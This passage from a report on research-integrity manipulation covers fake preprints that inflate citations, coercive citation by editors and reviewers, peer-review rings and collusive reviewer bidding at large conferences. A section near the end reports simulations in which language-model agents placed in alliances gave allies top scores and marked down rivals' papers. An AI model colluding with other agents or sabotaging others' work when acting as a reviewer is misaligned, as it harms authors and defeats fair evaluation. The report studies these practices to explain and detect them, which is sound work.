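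Hao says he has "zero involvement in the creation or publication of these preprints". He says he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to retract the papers. He suspects somebody with the same name impersonated him. The first fake paper also frequently cited a postgraduate student in Sydney, who has denied involvement too and asked SSRN to take the paper down.

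Nobody has established who uploaded the papers. Hao's gain is a reason to ask him about them, but it isn't evidence that he ordered them, since anyone can cite his work. Liebel pointed out that somebody could use the same method to discredit a colleague. It is also unclear whether anyone was paid.

The method weakens two of the constraints on an ordinary ring. A language model can reword a paper in minutes, so each citation takes very little work, and an invented author has no reputation to lose when a server takes the paper down. The remaining defence is to count fewer sources, but much of the best work in computer science appears at conferences, and indexes that leave conferences out undercount it. Google Scholar includes conferences, but it also counts the fake papers.

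### When a small field is a good excuse

Editors of suppressed journals often reply that their field is small or new and has few other journals to cite. Journals in a small field do normally cite one another heavily.

Although a small field explains how many citations the journals exchange, it doesn't explain why those citations should go mainly to papers from the last two years. Of all the citations that *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* gave *Chemical Methodologies*, 87% were to papers in the Impact Factor window. The recipient's publisher, Sami Sajjadifar, attributed the citations to overlapping subjects and recent breakthroughs, and denied any ties to the other journal. Breakthroughs would favour recent papers in a way that overlap alone would not, so it is worth checking whether chemists who publish elsewhere also cited the same papers. Wiley says that its own investigation found no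 integrity issues.

A survey of recent work is the main legitimate reason for such a concentration of citations. Clarivate suppressed three history of economics journals in 2018, and their editors gave this defence in a letter published by the History of Economics Society (2018). They explained that a similar survey in 2016 had caused no trouble because its citations were not counted in the Impact Factor statistics, while those in the 2017 survey were. The earlier survey suggests that the format was an established practice and not a way to raise the Impact Factor.

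Some defences don't address the accusation. Robert Mendelsohn, who edits *Climate Change Economics*, said that Clarivate had suppressed his journal in 2024 because it received too many citations from *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. He answered that climate economists need to cite natural science. That explains why his journal would cite scientific ones, but not why so many environmental scientists were citing his journal.

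The editor of *Activities, Adaptation & Aging* blamed a new niche and a small number of articles, 17 in 2021 and 18 in 2022. His point about size is a good one, because with 35 articles in the window, ten extra citations would add almost 0.3 to the score. He also suggested that editorials introducing the articles in the same issue had magnified the journal's self-citation. But a citation to an article from the same year falls outside the window, so the editorials could matter only for articles that Clarivate dated to an earlier year.

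The defence is strongest when authors cited a paper for reasons unrelated to the journal that published it. Kojaku and colleagues found a group of four crystallography journals in which a paper in one journal had received 594 citations from two of the other journals. The paper describes software for working out crystal structures, and the two citing journals told authors who used the software to cite the paper. Without those citations, the publishing journal's Impact Factor would have been 22% lower. The citations reflected real use of the software, but they gave little information about the journal's other papers.

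## Coercive citation by editors and reviewers

Editors and reviewers can also get citations from authors who never agreed to a trade. Rice (2012) quotes a letter from an editor of *Leukemia* to an author whose paper was nearly accepted: "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references." The editor then asked for more references to the journal, giving no reason in the quoted passage except the low number.

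The economist Allen Wilhite and the management scholar Eric Fong surveyed researchers about coercive citation for a 2012 paper in *Science*. They defined a request as coercive if the editor asks only for citations to the editor's own journal, without saying that the manuscript lacks attribution or pointing to particular articles, authors or a body of work. Heneberg (2016) repeats this definition in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*.

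### Why authors comply

Let B be what an acceptance is worth to the author, c the trouble of adding the references, and p the amount by which refusing raises the chance of rejection. Complying pays when

$$pB > c.$$

If acceptance matters 1,000 times as much to an author as the trouble of adding a few references, complying is in the author's interest even if refusing raises the risk of rejection by only 0.2 percentage points.

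An editor sees the revised reference list before deciding on the paper, so coercion can work in a single exchange with a stranger, whereas members of a ring must trust each other. Unlike a ring member, the coerced author ends up no better off than if the editor had asked for nothing.

Coercion and collusion look much the same in citation data, because a published reference list doesn't record who asked for which citation. An editor who demands citations to their own journal produces journal self-citation. In *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, Fong and Wilhite (2017) mention groups of editors who told authors to cite the other editors' journals, which would look like citation stacking. A coercive reviewer receives citations from many authors without citing them back, so the citations are less mutual than in a ring. But a researcher whose methods are useful to strangers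 also receives citations this way.

### What authors report about editors

The 2012 survey drew 6,672 responses from researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40% of respondents knew of coercive citation and about 20% had experienced it. They named 175 of the 832 journals in the study as coercive. Heneberg reports that only 11% of those who received a request did not comply, although 28% of the requests were for five or more citations.

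Respondents named one journal 49 times, more than any other. The blog post *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) compares this with an average of 55 papers per journal and infers that some journals coerce most of their authors. The comparison doesn't support that inference, because that journal may have handled far more papers than average.

A journal known for coercing citations can gain them without sending authors a written request. Masip (2012), in *Coercive citations in academic journals*, notes that 57% of respondents said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to such a journal, even though 86% thought coercion inappropriate.

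For the follow-up, Fong and Wilhite sent surveys to more than 110,000 academics in 18 disciplines at American universities and got about 12,000 responses. Of those who responded, 14.1% reported coercion by an editor. This rate is lower than the one in the 2012 paper, probably because the follow-up added fields such as medicine and physics, where coercion was less common. It isn't evidence of a decline, because the figures for business and the social sciences come from the same 2010 surveys as the earlier paper's. The response rate was only about 10.5%, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

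The comparisons between groups fit the idea that editors pick authors who are unlikely to resist. Compared with full professors, assistant professors had about 42% higher odds of coercion (the chance of being coerced divided by the chance of not being coerced), and associate professors had 21% higher odds. Each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%, perhaps because a larger team has more people who might complain. Fong and Wilhite had also expected editors to target women, but men reported coercion slightly more often.

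Survey respondents named highly ranked journals as coercive more often than low-ranked ones, even when the comparison covered only the top 30 in each discipline. The researchers had expected the opposite, because low-ranked journals have less reputation to lose. Years of coerced citations may have raised the coercive journals' ranks, or journals that already ranked high may have been more willing to coerce, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

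In the same survey, more than 40% of respondents said they would probably pad a reference list for a journal known to coerce citations, and 15% admitted to padding grant proposals with citations to prestigious journals. People who had experienced coercion were more willing to pad. Also, 35.5% of respondents had added an *honorary author*, someone who contributed little or nothing, to a paper, and 20.8% had added one to a grant proposal.

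The reasons survey respondents gave for adding honorary authors to papers suggest that power matters more than exchange. The most common main reason was that the honorary author directed the laboratory (28.4%), followed by that person's ability to influence the respondent's career (21.4%). Fewer than 10% chose reciprocity, the motive closest to that of a ring's members.

### The *International Journal of Surgery*

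An editor can also write the demand for citations into the journal's rules. Riaz Agha, a London plastic surgeon, founded the *International Journal of Surgery* and a group of sister journals. He and his colleagues also wrote *reporting guidelines*, which list what a paper of a given type should contain. The journals' instructions told authors to follow the relevant guideline, name it and cite it. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) traced how this affected the Impact Factor of the *International Journal of Surgery*.

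Three of the guidelines, all published in the flagship in 2020 or 2021, received 1,185 citations in 2022. They accounted for 3.4 points of that year's Impact Factor of 15.3, which was close to the 16.9 of *JAMA Surgery*, the top journal in the field. Agha's team issued new versions every two years, so a recent one always counted toward the Impact Factor. Many of the citations came from the sister journals, so they were not self-citations. In 2024, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* cited Agha's work.

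The 3.4 points are an upper limit on what the rule added, because some authors would have cited the guidelines anyway. Two reviews on COVID-19 by Agha and colleagues added more, about five points. Without the five papers, the Impact Factor would have been 6.9.

The defence of the rule is that authors should credit a guideline they have used. Mario Malički, who works on research rigour at Stanford, told Retraction Watch that he supports broad citation requirements and that rankings could easily exclude such citations. A similar defence applies to the crystallography software that Kojaku and colleagues came across, because its citations recorded real use. But Agha's journals required authors to both use and cite the guidelines, so the citation count largely measured how many papers the journals published. Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician who helped with the analysis, accepts that guidelines often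 deserve citation but objects to requiring it regardless of context.

Some guidelines by other researchers appeared in several journals at once, and Agha also asked authors to cite the copy in the *International Journal of Surgery*. This request is harder to defend because readers can find the same guideline through any copy, so the choice matters mainly to the journal that gets the citation.

Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher, bought the group in 2022. Two years later Agha, who still edits several of the old journals, founded another publisher, Premier Science, and took the guidelines with him. The old journals kept the rule, so their authors began citing Premier Science. One of its guidelines, on the use of AI, received about 2,300 citations on Google Scholar, nearly all from the old group. Agha did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

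Wolters Kluwer has since dropped the requirement. Retraction Watch (2026) quotes the publisher as saying that the journals had asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever wrote it. Some guidelines that authors must still follow have their own citation requirements, and the publisher says it is working on the contradictions.

On 19 March 2026, a week after the first article appeared, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from the six journals in the group that have an Impact Factor. Under its *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*, Clarivate indexes the missed papers if a journal passes the re-evaluation. If the journal fails, those papers stay out, and the publisher normally has to wait at least two years before applying again. To date, about 85% of re-evaluated journals have failed. Clarivate would not tell Retraction Watch which concerns had prompted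 the hold, so the timing suggests a link to the citation rule but doesn't prove one. The re-evaluation was still under way when Retraction Watch reported the hold in May.

### Reviewers who ask for their own papers

A reviewer doesn't decide whether a journal publishes a paper, but a bad review can get it rejected. The most extreme documented case of coercive citation by a reviewer occurred at the journal *Bioinformatics*. *Reviewer-coerced citation* (Wren, Valencia and Kelso, 2019) reports that one reviewer's recent reviews asked for an average of 35 extra citations each, about 90% of them to the reviewer's own papers. The wording strongly suggested that the reviewer's recommendation depended on these citations, and the journal banned the reviewer.

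Pesquisa FAPESP's *Crackdown on fraudulent citations* identifies the reviewer as the biophysicist Kuo-Chen Chou, who also edited for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. The journal found that he sometimes reviewed under a pseudonym and sometimes added references to his own work without consulting the authors. Chou said that papers mentioned his algorithms because the algorithms worked well, and declined to answer questions about his citation practices.

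In *Citation manipulation* (2019), Fennell and Baas, who both work for Elsevier, looked for similar cases among 506,614 reviewers for the company's journals. They kept the 69,096 who had reviewed at least five papers and published at least five, then dropped those whose work was never cited in a paper they had reviewed, which left 54,821. For each of these, they calculated the share of all citations to the reviewer's work that came from papers the reviewer had reviewed. The median was about 1%, and the cutoff for outliers, set by a standard statistical rule, was 38%.

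More than 1,000 reviewers had outlying patterns. A specialist might show such a pattern innocently by reviewing papers on a narrow topic, so Fennell and Baas checked whether the citations were added during review. They called 98.5% of reviewers "innocent", meaning that fewer than 10% of the citations were added at that stage. For 0.1% of reviewers, more than 90% were. The other 1.4% fell in between.

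Fennell and Baas admit that these cutoffs are arbitrary. Kleis, in *WUR and Elsevier expose citation fraud*, counts 433 suspects who proposed citations to their own work at least half the time. Either way, the share of suspects is around 1% or less. This figure covers only reviews for Elsevier, and dishonest reviewers may be hard to follow across journals because they can hold many accounts.

These shares can be low even if many authors have met a coercive reviewer, because authors face many reviewers over a career. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, a study of bias in peer review, cites a survey of 220 researchers at an American health institute in which 22.7% had met reviewers who wanted unnecessary references to their own publications. If 1% of reviewers coerce, an author who has received 26 reviews has a 23% chance of having met at least one.

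### Does a citation change the verdict?

A reviewer may also score a paper more generously because it already cites them, without asking for anything. Stelmakh and colleagues point out in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) that simply comparing papers that cite their reviewers with papers that don't is unreliable, because stronger papers may have longer reference lists and reviewers whose work is cited may know the subject better. Their estimates from two conferences indicate that reviewers gave much higher scores to submissions that cited them.

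*Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025) controls for differences between papers by comparing reviewers of the same version of the same article. The study covers 37,332 reviews at four journals from the publisher F1000, which publish every version of an article with its signed reviews. Authors learn who their reviewers are only between the first and second versions.

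Citing a reviewer made no clear difference to whether they approved the first version of an article. The odds of approval were 0.84 times as high when the article cited the reviewer, with a margin of error that includes no effect. On later versions the odds were 1.61 times as high, a 60% chance of approval with a citation compared with 48% without one.

Barnett also looked at 441 reviews by reviewers who were not cited in the first version of the article and who brought up their own papers. Of these reviewers, 92% approved the second version when the authors had added a citation to their work, compared with 76% when the authors had not. Barnett concludes that some reviewers treat peer review as a transaction. That is plausible, but this comparison was unplanned and did not match reviewers of the same article. Authors who added the citation may also have followed the reviewer's other advice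 more closely, and earned approval that way.

### When a request is fair

Journals choose reviewers for their expertise, so a reviewer's own work will sometimes be what a paper has missed. Jan-Willem van Groenigen, an editor who worked on the Elsevier project, made this point to Kleis and added that an algorithm can't tell whether a reviewer meant well. In a survey that Barnett cites, only 5% of editors objected in principle to reviewers citing their own articles.

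Wilhite and Fong's definition doesn't help much with reviewers, because it treats a request as less suspect if it names specific articles, and Chou named dozens. A better check is whether the reviewer explains what each paper would add to the argument. Barnett sampled 20 reviews in which reviewers cited themselves. Some gave specific reasons, while others just offered publications that the authors "might consider referencing". An earlier study of reviews found that reviewers more often gave no rationale when they requested citations to their own work than when they requested citations to other people's.

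A reviewer who cites their own papers and withholds approval is not necessarily coercing the authors. In Barnett's data, reviewers who cited their own papers in a review of a later version had 0.15 times the odds of approving it, but the figure was almost the same, 0.18, for reviewers who cited other people's papers. Reviewers who think a paper has gaps tend both to suggest reading and to withhold approval.

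Reviewers who cited other people's work were more likely than their fellow reviewers to reject a paper outright by choosing "Not approved", but those who cited their own work were not. Barnett suggests that the self-citing reviewers may have wanted to give the authors a chance to add the citation. These reviewers may also just have found smaller faults.

A single request seldom shows whether a reviewer is coercing citations, and the reviewer's record across many papers is better evidence. Experts sometimes review papers that don't need to cite their work, so relevance is a poor explanation when a reviewer asks for dozens of citations to their own work in every review. But a search for these requests misses reviewers who push a colleague's papers, a problem van Groenigen considers much harder to tackle. If the colleague does the same for them, the two form a ring, and the authors whose papers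 they review supply the citations.

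## Peer-review rings: getting to judge an ally's paper

Members of a ring can trade favourable reviews only if the journal or conference assigns them each other's papers, so they need some influence over those assignments. At many journals, authors have that influence because editors ask them to suggest reviewers. Large conferences use software to assign papers, but reviewers can influence it by bidding to review their allies' submissions.

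### Authors who suggest their own reviewers

Editors often struggle to find willing reviewers, so it saves them work when authors suggest some. In 2012 the editor of a medicinal chemistry journal became suspicious because reviews of papers by Hyung-In Moon, a plant researcher in South Korea, often arrived within 24 hours. Moon admitted that he had written many of the reviews himself. According to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, he had suggested real and invented scientists as reviewers, often with email addresses that led to him or his colleagues. Several journals retracted 28 papers in all.

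A larger case came to light in May 2013. An author told Ali Nayfeh, the editor of the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, that he had received emails from two people who claimed to be reviewing his paper. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two used Gmail accounts. When the publisher, Sage, wrote to the scientists whose names were on the emails, one replied that he hadn't sent anything and didn't work in the field.

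About 20 people at Sage worked on the investigation, which took 14 months. They traced the papers each account had submitted or reviewed. They also compared the wording of the reviews, the reference lists and the time each review took, which was sometimes only a few minutes. They found 130 suspicious accounts and a group of authors who reviewed and cited each other abnormally often. In July 2014 Sage retracted 60 papers. For most of them, the journal had used only reviewers the authors had nominated.

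Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, was a co-author of nearly all 60 papers. He had opened several accounts under false names and used one to review his own paper, according to Sage's news release, which infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014) reproduces. Chen later took sole responsibility, though Sage thought others at his university might have taken part. Sage refused to reinstate any of the papers, even for authors who knew nothing about the scheme.

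Ordinary rings are fragile because a member can accept a favour and fail to return it. Fake reviewers remove this problem, since the person who writes the review is also the person who benefits. If Chen really acted alone, his false accounts were closer to a spammer's boosting pages, which exist only to raise one target's score, and were not strictly a ring.

Later cases were often larger. In 2017 Springer retracted 107 papers from *Tumor Biology* after finding reviews submitted under real researchers' names from fake email addresses. Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017) adds that some authors may have used an editing service, which may have supplied the reviews. Like a citation mill's customer, an author who pays such a service has no favour to return.

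Sage has retracted more than 1,500 papers from the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* for problematic peer review and other issues, according to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026). It retracted 43 more from that journal in July 2026 and 34 from another journal in August. The article reports that the notices mention signs of third-party involvement. They don't establish whether the authors had arrangements with one another, so these totals can't be used to count rings.

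A network uncovered by the publisher Frontiers looks much more like a ring, because its reviewers were real people. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) describes about 35 authors who may have colluded by reviewing papers without disclosing conflicts of interest. Frontiers confirmed misconduct, including citation manipulation, in 122 of its articles and thought that more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers deserved a closer look. Frontiers prints reviewers' names, and the investigation began when a reader recognised one who seemed to have a conflict.

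Identity checks would have stopped Chen's aliases but not this network. *Tackling paper mills* (Soulière, 2026) describes a workshop where nearly 200 participants disagreed about how best to prevent review fraud. They proposed limits on author-suggested reviewers, identity checks, and monitoring of the speed and quality of reviews. An editor who ignores authors' suggestions avoids both invented reviewers and the authors' friends, but has to find experts without help.

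### Bidding at conferences

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Michael Littman, a computer scientist who has helped organise several large conferences, described a ring at one of them. Reviewers couldn't see who had written each paper, so the members told one another their papers' titles. They hid their conflicts of interest, bid to review each other's papers and wrote very positive reviews. Some also lobbied the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, or sent threatening emails to other reviewers.

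Littman didn't name the conference, and he relied on an unpublished analysis by its chairs. He explains how a ring can work but not how common rings are. He also suggests that senior researchers have trapped some junior ones in rings. Leaving may harm those junior researchers more than writing a dishonest review would, which gives them a reason to stay other than the hope of future favours.

One friendly review can matter a lot because many decisions are close. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

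Conferences with thousands of papers assign reviewers by solving an optimisation problem. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, give the version that AAAI used in 2025. Let S be the similarity between paper p and reviewer r, which stands for how well that reviewer is likely to review that paper. Let x be 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not. The software chooses the assignments that solve

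$$\max_x \sum_{p,r} x_{p,r}\,S_{p,r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r x_{p,r}=\ell_p, \qquad \sum_p x_{p,r}\le \ell_r .$$

The software maximises the total similarity over all assigned reviewer-paper pairs, while giving each paper ℓₚ reviewers and each reviewer at most ℓᵣ papers.

Bids affect the similarity S. For its 2026 conference, AAAI started with a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the paper's text matched the reviewer's past work, and raised it to a power that depended on the bid. The power was 0.25 for an "eager" bid, 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". With a text score of 0.5, an eager bid raises the similarity to 0.84, no bid leaves it at 0.5, and a "not willing" bid lowers it to almost zero. A reviewer who didn't bid would need a text score of 0.84 to match the eager one.

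AAAI had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers in the first phase of the conference. Cui and colleagues calculated that the method used in 2025 would have produced 950 pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers and were assigned to review them. Many of these pairs were probably innocent, since people who work on the same topic want to read each other's papers. AAAI instead used a new method that penalised such pairs and limited the probability of any one assignment, and it produced none of them.

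The problem returned in 2026, before the 2027 conference. AAAI posted a first statement about possible collusion on 28 July and followed it in August with a letter to its community. The letter announced three measures:

1. The software may not create any 2-cycle from mutual bids during the two main rounds of assignment.
2. It applies a heavy penalty to 2-cycles without mutual bids, but can still create them where a field is narrow or reviewers are scarce.
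3. The programme committee audits the reviews in any remaining 2-cycles for unusual or unsupported scores. This includes mutual-bid 2-cycles that arise later, for instance when organisers bring in emergency reviewers.

AAAI also reminded authors that arranging reciprocal reviews can lead to rejection of their papers or a multi-year ban. The letter mentions evidence of attempts to coordinate bids, but does not say how many people were involved or show that any attempt succeeded.

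The measures target 2-cycles, in which two authors review each other's papers at the same conference. They miss groups of three in which each author reviews the next one's paper, and pairs who take turns at successive conferences. Rings can also use stolen identities or mislead the text-matching software, so even a ban on bidding would not prevent all collusion.

### The chance of meeting an ally

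Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, work out how likely a paper is to reach an ally of its author. Suppose that R reviewers judge each paper, that the author has m allies, and that the pool contains A people including the author. If the conference draws reviewers at random from the other A − 1, the expected number of allies among them is

$$E=\frac{Rm}{A-1}.$$

Li and colleagues call E the *exposure*. The first reviewer drawn is an ally with probability m/(A − 1), which equals E/R. Each draw that misses the allies leaves fewer other people in the pool, so the next reviewer is slightly more likely to be an ally. The chance of missing the allies in all R draws therefore satisfies

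$$P(\text{no ally})\ \le\ \left(1-\frac{E}{R}\right)^{R}\ \le\ e^{-E}.$$

This gives a lower bound on the chance of meeting at least one ally. The upper bound is simpler, since the chance of at least one ally cannot exceed the expected number of allies. Together they give

$$1-e^{-E}\ \le\ P(\text{at least one ally})\ \le\ E.$$

In a pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper, a member of a 20-person ring has 19 allies and an exposure of 0.0076, so fewer than one in 100 of the ring's papers would reach an ally. An ally's top score changes the decision only if the paper is close enough to the cutoff, which was true of about 31% of such papers in the simulations. If the pool doubles and the ring doesn't grow, the ring's chances roughly halve.

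Bidding removes this protection. Suppose that the conference grants each ally's bid with probability g, independently, before it fills the remaining places at random. The probability that it grants none of the m bids is (1 − g)^m, so

$$P(\text{at least one ally})\ \ge\ 1-(1-g)^m .$$

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula. With 19 allies and g at 10%, the chance is at least 86%, whether the pool has 1,000 members or 10,000. The table gives the share of a ring's papers that won acceptance through collusion in a simulated pool of 10,000:

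| Ring | Random assignment | g = 10% | g = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 0.055% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 20 members | 0.243% | 42.7% | 71.0% |

The 71.0% is close to the maximum possible, because the simulated conference accepts 27% of papers and roughly that share of the ring's papers would have been accepted without collusion.

The bound holds for any pool size only if g stays the same as the conference grows. That seems plausible, because papers and reviewers tend to increase together. If each reviewer still bids on the same number of papers, an ally faces no more competition for a particular paper.

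To keep the chance of meeting an ally below x, the formula requires

$$g\ \le\ 1-(1-x)^{1/m}.$$

For x = 10%, g must stay below 2.6% for a ring of five and below 0.55% for a ring of 20. Capping the probability that any given reviewer is assigned any given paper can enforce this, but it also makes honest bids less useful.

Real conferences look for reviewers who know a paper's topic, so the reassuring result for random assignment needs care too. If only 100 people could plausibly review a paper, a member of a five-person ring has an exposure of about 0.16 even at a conference with 10,000 reviewers, which is 100 times the exposure if reviewers were drawn from the full pool. A larger conference lowers this exposure only if it has more reviewers in the paper's speciality.

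Rings also succeed more often when each paper has fewer reviewers. With bidding in a pool of 1,000, cutting the number of reviewers per paper from four to two raised a five-person ring's success rate from 30% to 46%, because one ally's score then made up half the average. In pools of 50, dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging removed 31% of a ring's advantage.

### When reviewers also mark down rivals

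Conference reviewers are usually authors too, so the papers they judge compete with their own. Li and colleagues call it *sabotage* when a reviewer gives a competitor's paper a lower score than it deserves. In their main simulation, 500 agents in five research areas write and review papers over 20 rounds. A colluder gives an ally's paper the top score, and a saboteur lowers a rival's score by two levels, for example from 6 to 3 on the conference's scale. Each dishonest review has a 1% chance of being audited, and an agent who fails an audit cannot submit for two rounds.

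Collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while sabotage changed 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, and collusion barely changed it. Scores at a conference with rings may therefore look informative overall, even though some authors have unfairly lost their places.

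Belonging to a ring makes sabotage more rewarding. If a saboteur pushes an accepted paper below the cutoff, one rejected paper takes its place. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to replace it and the saboteur wrote two of them, the expected gain is 0.02 acceptances. For a saboteur in a ring of five whose members have two such papers each, the expected gain is 0.10 acceptances across the whole ring. The risk of an audit is the same in both cases.

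Conference rules can also give reviewers more reason to hold down their rivals' scores. In some simulations, authors with higher past scores could submit more papers. Reviewing agents then took 61% of their chances to sabotage, compared with 10% when everyone could submit the same number. The total quality of the accepted papers fell by 13.5%, compared with 1.5% under equal limits.

Li and colleagues also tested a rule like the one that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, adopted for 2027, which lets only authors with accepted papers at major venues review. In the simulation, when everyone was honest, agents who could review from the start did about as well as those who could not. With sabotage, the initial reviewers had 0.316 acceptances per round and the others had 0.287, because only reviewers can mark anyone down.

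With a single ring in an area of 100 agents, members gained most when the ring had about 35 members, at 84% more acceptances each. The best size in Xing and Brian's model was much smaller, at five to nine partners. In that model, unlike in these simulations, a larger ring made each review easier to detect.

When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 members competed in the same area, members of rings of up to five did worse than if nobody had colluded. Members of the largest ring gained 0.173 acceptances per round. A researcher who joins a small ring in self-defence may therefore still lose, though staying out was slightly worse than belonging to a ring of three.

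The damage to quality rose steeply with the size of the ring. A ring of 10 in an area of 100 lowered the total quality of the accepted papers by 0.5%, a ring of 50 by 14.8% and a ring of 90 by 41.2%.

In another set of simulations, agents chose their own allies. Exposure predicted the damage much better than the number of allies did. With about 100 allies each, agents lowered the quality of accepted papers by 18.3% in a pool of 250 but by only 2.7% in a pool of 1,000. A curve fitted to pools of up to 250 predicted that collusion would replace 27.1% of the accepted papers in the pool of 1,000, and in the simulation it replaced 26.9%. These agents could not bid on papers, so the result has the same limits as random assignment.

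### Language models as ring members

Li and colleagues then replaced the numerical agents with language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Fifty agents, including two rings of five, played ten rounds in one research area. The model received a separate prompt for each decision, with the rules, the payoffs and the agent's situation. Ring members were told they belonged to an informal alliance of five researchers. A reviewer could report its honest score or, if that simulation's rules allowed it, mark down a rival or give an ally the top score.

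The table gives the share of chances to mark down an outsider's paper that the agents took, with a fixed limit on submissions:

| Model | Goal given to ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek | Their own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen | The ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen | Their own acceptances | 26% | 15% |

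The goal of maximising the ring's joint acceptances seems to explain only part of why ring members sabotaged more often than others. That goal gives them a reason to sabotage, as the arithmetic above shows, but when the researchers told members to count only their own papers, 44% of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Among the numerical agents, ring members with the individual goal sabotaged slightly less than others.

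Li and colleagues attribute the remainder to in-group bias, which earlier studies had found in language models. The models may instead have taken the word "alliance" as a hint about how to behave. The experiment didn't vary the wording, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who puts agents into named teams and has them judge outsiders' work should test for this effect.

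Ring members also gave allies' papers the top score about 95% of the times they could, including when their stated goal was only to get their own papers accepted. According to Li and colleagues, the prompts gave reviewers a list of their allies' submissions but no record of whether those allies had helped them before. The favours therefore seem to have depended on group membership, not on getting a favour back, which meets the first part of this report's test for collusion. The prompt offered the dishonest score as an option, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have thought of it themselves.

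In some runs, DeepSeek agents picked their own allies. They accepted only about a fifth of the proposals they received and later kept most of the bargains they made.

Two results make it harder to generalise from these agents. Qwen authors asked for more papers than their budget or submission limit allowed in at least half of their decisions, which suggests that the model often misunderstood the game or ignored its rules. Sabotage reduced the quality of accepted papers with numerical agents but not with DeepSeek agents. In the DeepSeek runs with the fixed limit, total quality was 8.4% higher with sabotage than without it. DeepSeek authors were also more likely to submit at least one paper in the runs with sabotage, which may partly explain the increase. Rings encouraged sabotage with both models, but the effect of sabotage on the conference depended on how the agents behaved as authors.

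### Following a bid through to the score

Li and colleagues set g by assumption. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead obtained g from simulated bidding, and followed the effects of the bids through to paper assignments and review scores. They had a language model play reviewers based on the profiles of 140 real researchers, and created 100 synthetic papers for them to review. Ninety-two of the reviewers were also authors. In the collusive versions of the conference, about 18 or about 47 of these authors, depending on the version, belonged to rings of two or three. The researchers compared these versions with an honest one that used the same papers, reviewers and assignment software.

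The rings were realistic in that members targeted only partners' papers that were among the 20 closest to their own expertise, so an honest reviewer could plausibly have bid on the same papers. The researchers instructed colluders to place the highest possible bid on each target. When bidding honestly, the same reviewers placed that bid on only 16–18% of these papers.

Colluders received 62–64% of the partner papers they bid for, compared with 18–23% in the honest versions. Because some papers had more than one ally bidding for them, a higher share of the targeted papers went to at least one ally: 72–77%, compared with 28–30% in the honest versions.

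These success rates are well above the 30% that Li and colleagues used as their higher value of g, partly because the assignment software gave bids so much weight. It added twice the value of the bid to the measure of expertise, so the gap between the two highest bids was worth two points, more than the whole range of the expertise measure. A reviewer who made the highest bid would normally beat one who made the next highest, even if the second reviewer knew far more about the topic. Rings should succeed less often at a conference that gives bids less weight.

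Colluders who got to review an ally's paper scored it about two points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10, than honest reviewers of the same paper did. Some had instructions to promote the paper strongly, and others to give the highest score that an honest expert might plausibly give. With 18 colluders, the strong promoters averaged 7.45, the subtle ones 6.50, and honest reviewers of the targeted papers 4.90. With three reviewers per paper, a targeted paper's average score rose by 0.84 to 0.89 points if it reached an ally and hardly changed if it didn't.

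The effects on the whole conference were modest:

| | Honest | About 18 colluders | About 47 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review score | 4.34 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Correlation with reference quality | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Papers shared with the reference top 30 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.9 |

The reference scores came from another language model, which judged the papers without knowing about the collusion. With half the authors colluding, many papers received a boost, and some of the boosts probably cancelled out in the ranking. Some papers may have lost their places even though the overlap with the top 30 stayed steady, because a colluder's paper can displace an equally good one without changing the overlap. Xing and Brian's simulation had a similar result.

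Zhou and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could find the colluders from bids and authorship alone. One method looks for reviewers who reject most papers and bid positively on a few. It ranked the colluders as less suspicious than when they bid honestly, because they kept their ordinary bids and only added strong ones. Another method looks for pairs who bid on each other's papers. It rated the colluders as fairly suspicious, but it rated the same people as almost as suspicious in the honest version, where they only shared interests.

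Methods that search for tightly connected groups could find most colluders or accuse few innocent people, but not both. One found 16 of the 18 colluders by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. In the version with honest bids, it had flagged 17 of the same 18 people. When the researchers kept only the strongest bids, a method called TellTail flagged about four people, of whom about three were colluders, but it missed most of the rings. Keeping only those bids also required knowing that colluders would use them, which an organiser wouldn't know in advance.

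These detection results come from one honest conference and two collusive ones, and the methods had no access to reviewer assignments or scores. An organiser could check whether a reviewer who bid strongly on a partner's paper was assigned it and then gave it a much higher score than the other reviewers did.

### From simulated venues to real ones

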